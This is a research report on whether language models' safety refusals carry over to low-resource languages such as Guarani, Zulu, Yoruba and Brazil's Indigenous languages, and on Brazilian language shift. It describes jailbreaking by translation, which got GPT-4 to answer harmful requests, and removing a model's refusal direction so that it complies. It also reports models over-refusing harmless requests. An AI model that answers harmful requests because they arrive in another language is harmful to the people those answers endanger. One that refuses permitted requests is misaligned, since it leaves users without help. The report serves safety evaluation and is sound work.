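Yong and colleagues also found that half of the English-only papers never name the language studied, while every paper on other languages does. This omission makes coverage harder to judge, because a reader may assume that a training method shown to halve harmful answers in English does so in every language.

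### What developers disclose about refusal training

There is less public information about the languages used in refusal training than about those used in safety tests. Yong and colleagues checked the reports for 24 of the highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one. That count is a fair measure of what an outsider could know in early 2025, though developers may have done more than they reported.

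The newest cards contain little more detail. Anthropic writes that it trained Fable 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and that further training aligned its behaviour with a published set of values. It adds that Claude usually replies in the user's language and that quality varies by language. Anthropic employs crowd workers to compare answers and try to provoke harmful ones, but does not say which languages they work in, so it is unclear in which languages they can judge a refusal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the Fable 5.2 card, reports no meaningful change in the section on training.

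OpenAI describes its methods at more length but also doesn't mention languages. It trained GPT-6 Astra to reason about its safety rules before answering, used attacks from other models to make it harder to jailbreak, and built stricter limits for users under 18 into the training. To test whether the resistance to jailbreaks carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker model it had kept out of training. A developer could apply the same design to languages by leaving Portuguese out of the refusal examples, testing the model in Portuguese, and publishing how the results differ from those in a language included in the training.

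A developer might withhold its list of training languages because attackers would learn which ones to try first and competitors could learn something about the company's data. The first risk is smaller than it seems, since anyone can already send a chatbot the same request in 20 languages and compare the answers. Qwen Team published this information for Qwen3Guard, and Azmi and colleagues did so for their further training of Sailor2, both without apparent harm.

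Azmi and colleagues disclosed that their examples were all in Indonesian, so readers can tell that Sailor2's improvement in Javanese came from training in Indonesian. If Claude or ChatGPT got a good result in Portuguese, readers couldn't tell why, because the developer might have collected thousands of Portuguese examples or none. If the refusals came from Portuguese examples, Guarani Kaiowá would probably need examples of its own, but if they had spread from English, they might also spread to Kaiowá once the model understood it well enough.

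## Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16 per cent of a set of harmful requests in Guarani and to 53 per cent of the same requests in Zulu. It refused almost the same share in both languages, 18 per cent in Guarani and 17 per cent in Zulu. It neither answered nor refused the rest, which made up two-thirds of the requests in Guarani and less than a third in Zulu. GPT-4's poor grasp of Guarani therefore explains much of the low rate of harmful answers in that language.

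### The 2023 test of GPT-4

These figures come from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). The researchers used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into twelve other languages, including Guarani (most likely the Paraguayan variety), and translated GPT-4's answers back into English. They classed an answer as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one useful step towards it. They classed it as a refusal if GPT-4 identified the request as harmful and declined, and as unclear in all other cases.

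GPT-4's unclear answers took several forms. It sometimes repeated phrases until the text made no sense, or mistook the "script" of a computer program for the script of a play. It answered a Guarani request about spying on people with a drone by saying, in Spanish, that the sentence was in Guarani, one of the most widely spoken Indigenous languages of Paraguay.

The test's best-known figure, 79 per cent, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). It therefore describes someone who can try all four, and the rate for each language alone was much lower.

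### Separating comprehension from refusal

The three classes make it possible to estimate two things that a harmful-answer rate mixes. The comprehension rate is the share of requests that the model understands well enough to answer or refuse on topic. In this test it is roughly the harmful answers plus the refusals, which is 34.2 per cent for Guarani. The conditional refusal rate is the share of the harmful requests it understood that the model refuses. For Guarani, this is the 18.3 per cent refused divided by 34.2 per cent, or 53 per cent.

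The table gives both rates for six of the languages, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Comprehension rate | Conditional refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 99 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 94 | 86 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 88 | 51 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 70 | 24 |
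| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 34 | 53 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 33 | 14 |

The harmful-answer rate follows from the other two:

harmful-answer rate = comprehension rate × (1 − conditional refusal rate)

GPT-4 understood 34 per cent of the Guarani requests and gave harmful answers to 47 per cent of those, which produces the 16 per cent in the table (0.34 × 0.47). If it had understood 90 per cent of the requests and still refused 53 per cent of those, the harmful-answer rate would have been about 42 per cent (0.90 × 0.47). To keep the rate at 16 per cent, it would have had to refuse about 82 per cent of the requests it understood.

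This is an illustration, not a forecast, but Scots Gaelic is close to a real case of it. GPT-4 refused about half of the requests it understood in Scots Gaelic, much as in Guarani, but it understood 88 per cent of all requests in Scots Gaelic, compared with 34 per cent in Guarani. It gave harmful answers to 43 per cent of the Scots Gaelic requests.

### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that if GPT-4 had understood more of the requests, it would have refused the additional ones as often as those it already understood, but the two groups may well differ. Guarani borrows many words from Spanish, and one request that GPT-4 refused, about accessing confidential data, contained "código", "ilegalmente" and "dato confidencial". A model could recognise the harm in that sentence while knowing very little Guarani. If GPT-4 mostly understood requests of this kind, it might have refused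 the others less often, and 42 per cent would be too low. But a model that learns more Guarani may also get better at recognising harm in it, in which case 42 per cent would be too high.

Any comparison limited to requests that a model understood has the same problem, because it compares all the English requests with an unrepresentative subset of the Guarani ones. For this reason, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses such a comparison only as a secondary check. In its main experiment, dropping the requests that Gemini had misunderstood moved the estimates for Spanish and Chinese by less than one percentage point, but in a smaller pilot it roughly halved one of the effects. The conditional refusal rate helps explain a low harmful-answer rate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language on refusals.

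The calculation also assumes that every unclear answer is a failure to understand and every refusal is a sign of understanding, and neither assumption is quite right. Yong, Menghini and Bach counted it as a refusal when GPT-4 replied that it did not understand the language. If half of the Guarani refusals were of that kind, the conditional refusal rate would drop to 36 per cent and the illustrative result would rise to 57. Conversely, GPT-4 often translated a request into English instead of acting on it, which counted as unclear even though a model that translates a sentence correctly has understood it. Errors in Google Translate may also have caused some of the unclear answers, but the study did not examine the causes.

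Finally, the Guarani estimate is based on only 178 requests that GPT-4 answered or refused. Chance alone could move the conditional refusal rate by about 7 points either way, so the illustrative result could be anywhere from 35 to 49 per cent.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Newer tests measure comprehension directly. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for Nigeria and translated them from English into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The results cover about 120 answers per model in each language. The table shows the results for three of the six models, in per cent.

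| Model | Language | Harmful | Refused | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | English | 13 | 34 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 28 | 27 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 13 | 69 | 98 |
| | Yoruba | 6 | 55 | 92 |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 12 | 67 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 18 | 47 | 50 |
| | Yoruba | 41 | 1 | 72 |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 23 | 37 | 55 |

Qwen3 32B in Yoruba had the lowest rate of harmful answers in the table, but it understood only 8 per cent of the requests and refused 1 per cent. In Pidgin, it understood 87 per cent, and its rate of harmful answers was 28 per cent, twice the English rate. Pidgin and Yoruba are very different languages, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of better comprehension, but the increase is consistent with what the Guarani illustration suggests.

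Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low harmful-answer rate in Yoruba even though it understood nearly all the requests, because it refused more than half of them. A low rate in a small language can therefore reflect real protection, and a developer can show this by publishing comprehension rates alongside harmful-answer rates.

GPT-4o mini is the most worrying of the three models, since it understood most of the Yoruba requests and refused almost none. Its comprehension figures need careful reading, though, because the scorers credited it with understanding only 50 per cent of the English requests, which is implausibly low. It refused 47 per cent of them, and the two figures add up to nearly 100, so the scorers probably marked many of its refusals as showing no understanding. They seem to have marked Gemini's refusals as showing understanding.

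The study also shows where the formula is too simple. Qwen3 32B understood 99 per cent of the English requests but gave harmful answers to only 13 per cent and refused 34 per cent. In most of the remaining cases it must have understood the request and written something harmless. Tests should count such answers separately, since they are neither refusals nor failures to understand. In Yoruba, by contrast, 11 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were harmful, although it understood only 8 per cent of the requests. It sometimes repeated the request word for word, which may explain how it could produce an insult without understanding the request.

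### Somali, and a check with harmless requests

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, put 100 harmful requests to four small open models in English and Somali. Its three classes resemble those of the GPT-4 test, so the formula applies directly. As in the Guarani illustration, the last column of the table shows the result if comprehension rises to 90 per cent and refusals do not change.

| Model | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Conditional refusal rate | Harmful at 90% comprehension |
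|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 60 | 30 | 86% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 25 | 71 | 86% | 12% |
| Aya 23 8B | 4 | 5 | 91 | 56% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 7 | 81 | 37% | 57% |

All four models gave harmful answers to at most 12 per cent of the Somali requests, but their rates differ widely in the illustration. Aya and Qwen gave harmful answers at the same rate, yet in the illustration Aya's rate would be more than three times Qwen's. Aya's figure is based on nine answers, so it could easily be far off.

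Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali, and the results cast doubt on Qwen's score, which was one of the better ones. Qwen answered none of the harmless requests on topic and refused 12 per cent of them, so it can hardly have understood the 25 harmful requests that it refused. It may have reacted to a familiar word, or to the English instruction to be harmless that accompanied every request. Gemma answered 62 per cent of the harmless requests on topic and refused 4 per cent, which makes its score of 86 per cent much more believable than Qwen's. Aya refused 34 per cent of the harmless requests but only 5 per cent of the harmful ones, which suggests that its refusals in Somali had little to do with harm.

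To do damage, a model must both understand a request and write a usable answer. Of the 30 harmful answers in Somali, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. One native speaker wrote the translations, checked a sample of the automated scores and labelled the harmless answers, so the study would benefit from a second reader.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

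The models that understood least in these tests were mostly small. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models, small and large, harmful requests in seven languages, along with the address of an English web page that contained the harmful information. As a separate check, they asked each model to summarise the aim of the request in English.

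The four smallest models identified the aim of 99 per cent of English requests, but only 10 to 48 per cent of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Once they had opened the page, their answers were harmful 64 per cent of the time in English and 53 per cent in those four languages. This apparent gain in safety came with more failures to produce a usable answer, which rose from 8 to 22 per cent, while refusals barely changed, at around a quarter of the answers.

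The four commercial models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, understood far more, and their harmful answers rose from 47 per cent in English to 61 per cent in the same four languages. All these rates are high because the page supplied the harmful content, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would answer the same requests without it. Scoring in the four smaller languages was also automated, and no native speaker checked it. Still, the contrast between small and large models is hard to explain if low-resource languages are risky only for models that understand them poorly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides similar evidence, because it found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones.

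### Evidence that refusals have improved

Researchers in South Africa found more encouraging results. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu with requests from MultiJail. When they sent a translated request on its own, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 per cent of the time, with 17 per cent in isiZulu and 13 per cent in Kiswahili. The choice of language clearly affected how many answers were nonsensical or irrelevant, but had no statistically significant effect on the number of harmful answers.

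This is a large drop from GPT-4's 53 per cent in Zulu. If the newer models understand at least 70 per cent of requests in Zulu, as GPT-4 did, then by the formula a harmful-answer rate below 10 per cent means that they safely handle at least 86 per cent of the requests they understand, whereas GPT-4 refused 24 per cent. The assumption that refusals stay the same while models improve therefore seems to have been wrong in Zulu, and it could also be wrong in Guarani.

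The comparison is rough, however. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests with the best machine translations, so one answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, and a modest effect of language could go unnoticed. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, which gave developers time to train against requests like these. The same models gave harmful answers far more often in longer conversations, including in English.

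The choice of requests seems to affect the results a great deal. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to fewer than 10 per cent of requests in each of the four languages of that test, but to 41 per cent of the Nigerian requests in Yoruba. Even in English, it answered 18 per cent of the Nigerian requests harmfully. More than half of these requests were new, and many concerned ethnic stereotypes or local politics, where it is harder to separate harmful from harmless. As with *IndoSafety*, a test without local requests could make a model look safer than it is.

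### What models understand of Indigenous languages

For Brazil's languages, much depends on how far models' comprehension has improved since 2023. *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Vasselli, Martínez Peguero et al., 2026) tested models from five families on 13 languages of Latin America. In the most informative task, a model saw a Spanish sentence with a word missing and chose among four words to fill the gap. It then repeated the task with the full sentence also shown in an Indigenous language. If the model could read the translation, its accuracy should rise.

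The table shows the rise in percentage points for seven of the languages and the three best models.

| Language | Speakers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.2 million | 45 | 34 | 36 |
| Guarani | 6.5 million | 42 | 40 | 23 |
| Nahuatl | 1.6 million | 39 | 26 | 29 |
| Aymara | 1.7 million | 31 | 22 | 3 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 26,000 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Wayuu | 420,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
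| Asháninka | 74,500 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All three models clearly made use of the Guarani. Asháninka, spoken in Peru and Brazil, gave no model a statistically significant advantage, although it has more speakers than Tikúna has in Brazil. Recognising a language was also much easier than reading it. GPT-4.1 correctly named Wayuu, a language of Colombia and Venezuela, in 92 per cent of cases, but gained nothing from a Wayuu translation. A chatbot that can name a user's language may therefore understand almost nothing the user writes in it.

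The strongest models in that study date from early 2025, and current ones probably do better. More recent evidence covers two Brazilian languages, but only open models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as a verb ending, and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The models scored roughly 55 to 70 per cent in Nheengatu and Borôro, where guessing would score 50, compared with 85 to 98 per cent in Portuguese. The other Brazilian languages in the test have fewer than 30 pairs each, too few for a reliable score.

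Chen and Jumelet also found that training a pretrained model to be a chatbot tends to weaken its grammar, most of all in small languages. The largest Gemma 3 model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing in the languages with the least text, and 7 per cent in those with the most. Refusal training is only one part of this stage, and they did not measure its effect separately.

Knowledge of grammar is an imperfect measure of comprehension, since a reader can understand a sentence without knowing which verb ending is right. Translation would be a more direct test, but as of August 2026, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues knew of no public translation benchmark for Nheengatu (*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, 2026).

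Given these results, the 16 per cent rate of harmful answers in Guarani is a poor guide to how current models behave. Models now read Guarani much better than GPT-4 seemed to in 2023, so the rate could have risen towards 42 per cent, or fallen to a few per cent if refusals improved as they appear to have done in Zulu. Repeating the test with a current model would cost little, and a Guarani speaker could correct the translations first. For Nheengatu or Asháninka, a low rate of harmful answers from models like those tested here would be very weak evidence of safety. A tester would also need harmless requests in the same language, and a speaker to mark which answers showed that the model had understood.

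## How far refusals learned in English carry over to other languages

A chatbot often refuses harmful requests in languages that its refusal training left out. In one experiment, refusal training in English alone was almost enough to make a model refuse in Portuguese. This carryover is much weaker in languages such as Tajik and Yoruba, and nobody has measured it in an Indigenous language of Brazil.

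### From a request to a refusal

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* explains that a language model has some parts that handle a particular language and others that represent concepts in a way many languages share. The model turns each token in a sentence into a long list of numbers, called activations, which a few dozen layers then change in turn. In the middle layers, "How do I forge a signature?" and its Portuguese translation produce similar activations.

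To find the part of the activations that matters for refusal, researchers give the model harmful and harmless requests and subtract one average from the other at a chosen layer:

r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a request's score is how far its activations lie along r. A high score makes the model refuse. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024. Removing the direction from a model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

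In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 14 languages. Removing the English direction eliminated most refusals in the other languages too, as did removing a direction found in German, Chinese or Thai. Refusal training in English therefore seems to build a mechanism that prompts in other languages can also trigger. The exception was Yoruba, the only one of the 14 languages that clearly had few digital resources.

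Take the student who asks in Kaingang for a note with a forged signature. For a refusal learned in English to carry over, the model has to connect the Kaingang words to the right concepts, distinguish the request from a harmless one, and give it a score high enough to trigger a refusal. Each step can fail if the model saw little Kaingang in pretraining:

- **Understanding.** The model may split the words into fragments that mean nothing to it, and reply about something else.
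- **Recognising harm.** It may grasp that the request is about a teacher's note but miss that the signature would be false.
- **Triggering refusal.** It may distinguish harmful from harmless requests but give both low scores. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 on average, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the averages in Kaingang are 5 and 1, the model will comply with most harmful requests even though it can tell them apart from harmless ones.

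The fix depends on which step fails. A model that cannot understand Kaingang needs training on more Kaingang text, but a small adjustment may be enough for one whose scores are too low.

### Which step fails

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to separate recognising harm from triggering refusal. They paired 385 harmful English requests with harmless ones of similar wording, such as a letter inciting violence against a group and a letter encouraging peace towards it. They used Google Translate to translate both sets into 17 other languages, then sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by how much training text each has. The top tier includes English and Spanish, and the lowest contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Javanese and Guarani. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse.

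Llama failed to refuse about 8 per cent of the harmful requests in the top tier and nearly 80 per cent in the lowest, where Qwen failed to refuse about 55 per cent and Aya about 35 per cent. These figures overstate the danger, because Ifebi and colleagues counted fluent answers that missed the point as successful attacks, along with every other answer that was not a refusal. They excluded answers that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language.

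For each language, Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Swahili. Qwen refused only 4 per cent of the harmful requests in Swahili, so its activations contained information about harm that did not lead to refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5 in the later layers, which suggests that the models had trouble recognising harm at all.

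Guarani scored worst on another measure, which checks whether harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. Its score was close to zero or negative in every layer of all three models, meaning the two groups were mixed together. The Guarani tested was most likely Paraguayan, and translation errors may have contributed to the low scores.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the activations that signal harm in English and those that signal it in each of the other languages. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for languages in the top tier and 85 to 90 degrees for those in the lowest. The cosine of the angle gives the share of a language's harm signal that lies in the English direction, which is 42 to 77 per cent in the top tier and less than 9 per cent in the lowest.

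*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* attributes more of the problem to the last step, turning recognition of harm into a refusal. It tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of web text. The models refused 88 per cent of harmful requests in the top group and 44 per cent in the lowest (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). A direction in the models' activations, calculated from the ten best-resourced languages, still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other 13, usually with an AUC above 0.85. But harmful requests in the lowest group scored lower along this direction, and adding it to the activations restored many of the refusals.

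The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of the six languages to adjust when the model refuses. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 44 to 67 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10 to 13 per cent. In Gemma, examples from one language helped almost as much in the other five as in that language, but in Llama they helped the others much less.

The two studies disagree about Yoruba, perhaps because their requests differed. *Minionese* paired harmful and harmless requests that differ by a few words, while the other study took them from separate collections, which a classifier could partly tell apart by topic or style. The *Minionese* result is therefore probably the better guide to whether a model can distinguish a forged note from a genuine one.

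### Related languages and weak signals

Being related to a large language sometimes helps a small one. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

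| Language | First-language speakers | Not refused | Not refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 25 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 88 | 41 |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 92 | 43 |

Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and the model behaved much as it did in English. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet, and its similarity to Persian seems to have helped very little. As in *Minionese*, the model may have given irrelevant answers to some of the requests it did not refuse. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native speakers of the three languages tested.

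Guarani Kaiowá and Mbya share the Latin alphabet with Paraguayan Guarani, so they avoid the difference in script that may have hindered Tajik. But Paraguayan Guarani has far less text than Russian, so it can help Kaiowá and Mbya less than Russian can help Belarusian.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated a direction for each language in the same way as for English and measured how much of the English signal it kept:

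share kept = (r_English · r_language) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. A result of 100 means the other language's direction contains the full English signal, and 0 means it contains none. Across three models and four languages, 11 of the 12 combinations kept less than 9 per cent of the signal, and several results were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which kept 27 per cent. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

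Oppong and colleagues tested literal translations and versions that native speakers had rewritten to sound natural locally. Refusals learned in English carried over to a similarly small extent in both, so unfamiliar local expressions do not seem to be the main cause of the weak carryover.

These results may make transfer look weaker than it is. The harmful requests came from a safety test, but the harmless Twi sentences came from a collection of translations, so the Twi direction partly reflects the difference between two kinds of text. Oppong and colleagues also took their main measurements at a single layer, whereas Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal best matched the English one at layers later than the one she had used. And *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found usable information about harm in Amharic and Swahili in the same versions of Llama and Qwen.

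Oppong and colleagues also give an ambiguous example. They describe a Swahili answer from Mistral as clear evidence that the model understood a request for a buyer of stolen goods and complied, but they write in a note beside it that Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had a limited understanding of the other.

### Training in English or in many languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models on different mixes of languages, whereas the studies above examine finished models. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, then trained them on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid.

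One mix contained only English. Another contained the six larger languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese). A third contained equal amounts of all 12 languages, adding Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Tested in | Before training | English only | Six larger languages | All 12 |
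|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Portuguese | 70.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| | Six larger languages | 59.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| | Six smaller languages | 59.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 70B | Portuguese | 74.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | Six larger languages | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| | Six smaller languages | 68.7 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English examples alone cut the larger model's rate of harmful answers in Portuguese from 74 per cent to 1.4 per cent. The same training left the rate in Slovenian at 20 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent after training in all 12 languages.

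The 12-language mix had 12 times as many examples as the English one, which could account for part of its advantage. But the mix of six larger languages had six times as many as the English one and still left a rate of 5.2 per cent in the smaller languages, so including a language seems to help beyond the effect of extra data.

In the 8B model, English-only training worked better in the smaller languages than the 12-language mix did. One reason may be that the model often switched to English. The share of answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still withholds the harmful information, but someone who reads only Kaingang would not understand it or know where else to look for help.

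Transfer also depends on its direction. After refusal training in English alone, the 8B model answered 6 per cent of requests in Latvian harmfully, but after training in Latvian alone it answered 35 per cent of requests in English harmfully. After training in Portuguese, the rates of harmful answers were 2 per cent in Spanish and 26 per cent in Latvian. A Brazilian developer who carried out refusal training only in Portuguese could therefore expect good results in Spanish, but would have little reason to expect them in Xavante.

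The models lost very little general knowledge in training. On a multilingual exam, the 70B model averaged 73.0 per cent before training and 72.7 after training in all 12 languages. The quality of its writing changed more. Its answers became more fluent in most cases but less grammatically correct, especially in the smaller languages.

These models may also have relearned refusals more easily than new models would, because they had been trained to refuse before other developers removed the effect of that training. In other cases refusals carry over less reliably, even between widely spoken languages. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* reports that training several small models only in English sometimes failed to make them safer in Italian, and that training in both languages repeatedly did worse than other methods.

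### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained their models on harmful requests only and did not report how often the models refused harmless ones. Such refusals would make chatbots even less useful to speakers of small languages, who may already get poor answers.

One method in *Low-Resource Safety Failures* raised Llama's refusals of harmful requests in Amharic from 10 to 93 per cent, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 7 to 84 per cent.

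*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in English and seven African languages. It includes 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, such as requests for a guide to cheating in online exams and a guide to getting an edge in them. The table shows the percentage of each set that five models refused. The African-language figures are averages for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

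| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Harmless, English | Harmless, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 76 | 45 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 93 | 72 | 59 |
| Grok 3 | 72 | 57 | 32 | 31 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86 | 85 | 52 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 89 | 46 | 42 |

The refusal rates for harmless requests are surprisingly high, partly because the requests are meant to look suspicious, so the rates are a poor guide to how often these models refuse everyday questions. An automated judge scored the answers, and it agreed with native speakers only 65 per cent of the time on a sample of harmful requests.

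Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, refusals of harmful requests in the African languages rose by 17 points, and so did refusals of harmless ones. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers, but on this test it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Grok did get better at this, since its refusals rose by 28 points for harmful requests and by 12 for harmless ones.

### Will better models close the gap?

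Optimists expect transfer to close the gap as models learn to read more languages. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Akinode and colleagues, in whose study native speakers judged answers to 50 harmful requests in each of six African languages. They rated 47 per cent of GPT-4o's answers as harmful and 22 per cent as refusals. For GPT-5.2, 26 per cent were harmful and 52 per cent were refusals. The conditional refusal rate, which leaves out answers that missed the point, rose from 32 to 67 per cent.

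Nawal and colleagues provide weaker support. When their small models understood a request, they answered harmfully about as often in the four lower-resource languages (71 per cent) as in English (68 per cent). This fits the idea that refusals carry over wherever comprehension does. But the models refused so rarely in English that their refusal rate had little room to fall in the other languages.

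The pessimistic view is that refusals learned in English don't carry over to languages with very little training text. The results for Bashkir, Tajik and the lowest tier of *Minionese* fit this view. A larger model doesn't necessarily help either. After English-only training, the 70B Llama gave more harmful answers in the six smaller European languages than the 8B version did.

Both views could be right about different languages. A model trained on plenty of text in a language can understand requests and refuse the harmful ones, while a model trained on almost none can do neither. With an amount in between, a model can understand harmful requests that it fails to refuse, as seems to have happened in Swahili with the small models in *Minionese*.

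Harmful answers also became more common as Grok improved in Amharic. On requests that Akinode and colleagues had collected for African settings, the share of off-target answers fell from 50 per cent in Grok 3 to 27 per cent in Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13 to 18 per cent. Refusals rose too, so most of the gain in comprehension led to safer behaviour, but some led to harmful answers.

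None of these studies tested an Indigenous language of Brazil, and even the languages in their lowest tiers are very different from a typical one. Yoruba has about 47 million speakers, and Akinode and colleagues chose only languages with more than 10 million, partly because they needed to find annotators. Bashkir, with 1.1 million, has nearly 700 times as many speakers as a Brazilian language with 1,600. Scottish Gaelic is much closer in size to Tikúna, but it has a long written tradition and Google Translate supports it.

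The difference in text is probably just as large. The Tajik National Corpus contains about 58 million words, yet Qwen refused only 8 per cent of the harmful requests in Tajik. A language with just a dictionary and a few schoolbooks has a tiny fraction of that much text. In such a language, current models will most likely fail at the first step and answer off topic, so better refusal training in English would change very little.

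Tikúna, Guarani Kaiowá and Brazil's other large Indigenous languages could move beyond that stage if developers collected enough text. Refusals might then improve along with comprehension, as they mostly have in the larger African languages, or they might lag behind for a model generation or two. Developers could check by running harmful and harmless requests in Tikúna each time a new model reads the language better. If refusals lag, developers could add Tikúna examples to the refusal training.

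## Language shift in Brazil from 1500 to the 2022 census

How much Tikúna text anyone can collect 30 years from now will depend on whether today's Tikúna children grow up speaking and writing the language. Most of the languages spoken in Brazil in 1500 have no speakers left. Epidemics and killings ended some, and others disappeared gradually as communities switched to another language, usually Portuguese.

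### What language shift is

Language shift occurs when a community gradually replaces its own language with another in daily life. The people survive, and may grow in number, while their language loses speakers. The Baré of the upper Rio Negro, in the north-western Amazon, once spoke an Arawak language. They switched to speaking Nheengatu in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and many now speak mainly Portuguese. IBGE counted 35,218 Baré in 2022, but their original language has hardly any speakers left in Brazil.

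A language can also disappear because its speakers die. *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) separates replacement by another language from sudden language death, which most often results from genocide and occasionally from a disaster such as a volcanic eruption. Lessons would not have saved the Akuntsu language of Rondônia, because gunmen working for ranchers killed most of the Akuntsu in the 1980s. The 2022 census counted three Akuntsu.

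The two causes often combine. If an epidemic kills half a village, the survivors may join a larger group and raise their children in its language.

A bilingual community undergoes language shift only when it stops using one of its languages. Among the Tukanoan peoples of the upper Rio Negro, people traditionally marry someone from another language group, so children grow up hearing several languages. Families have lived this way for generations.

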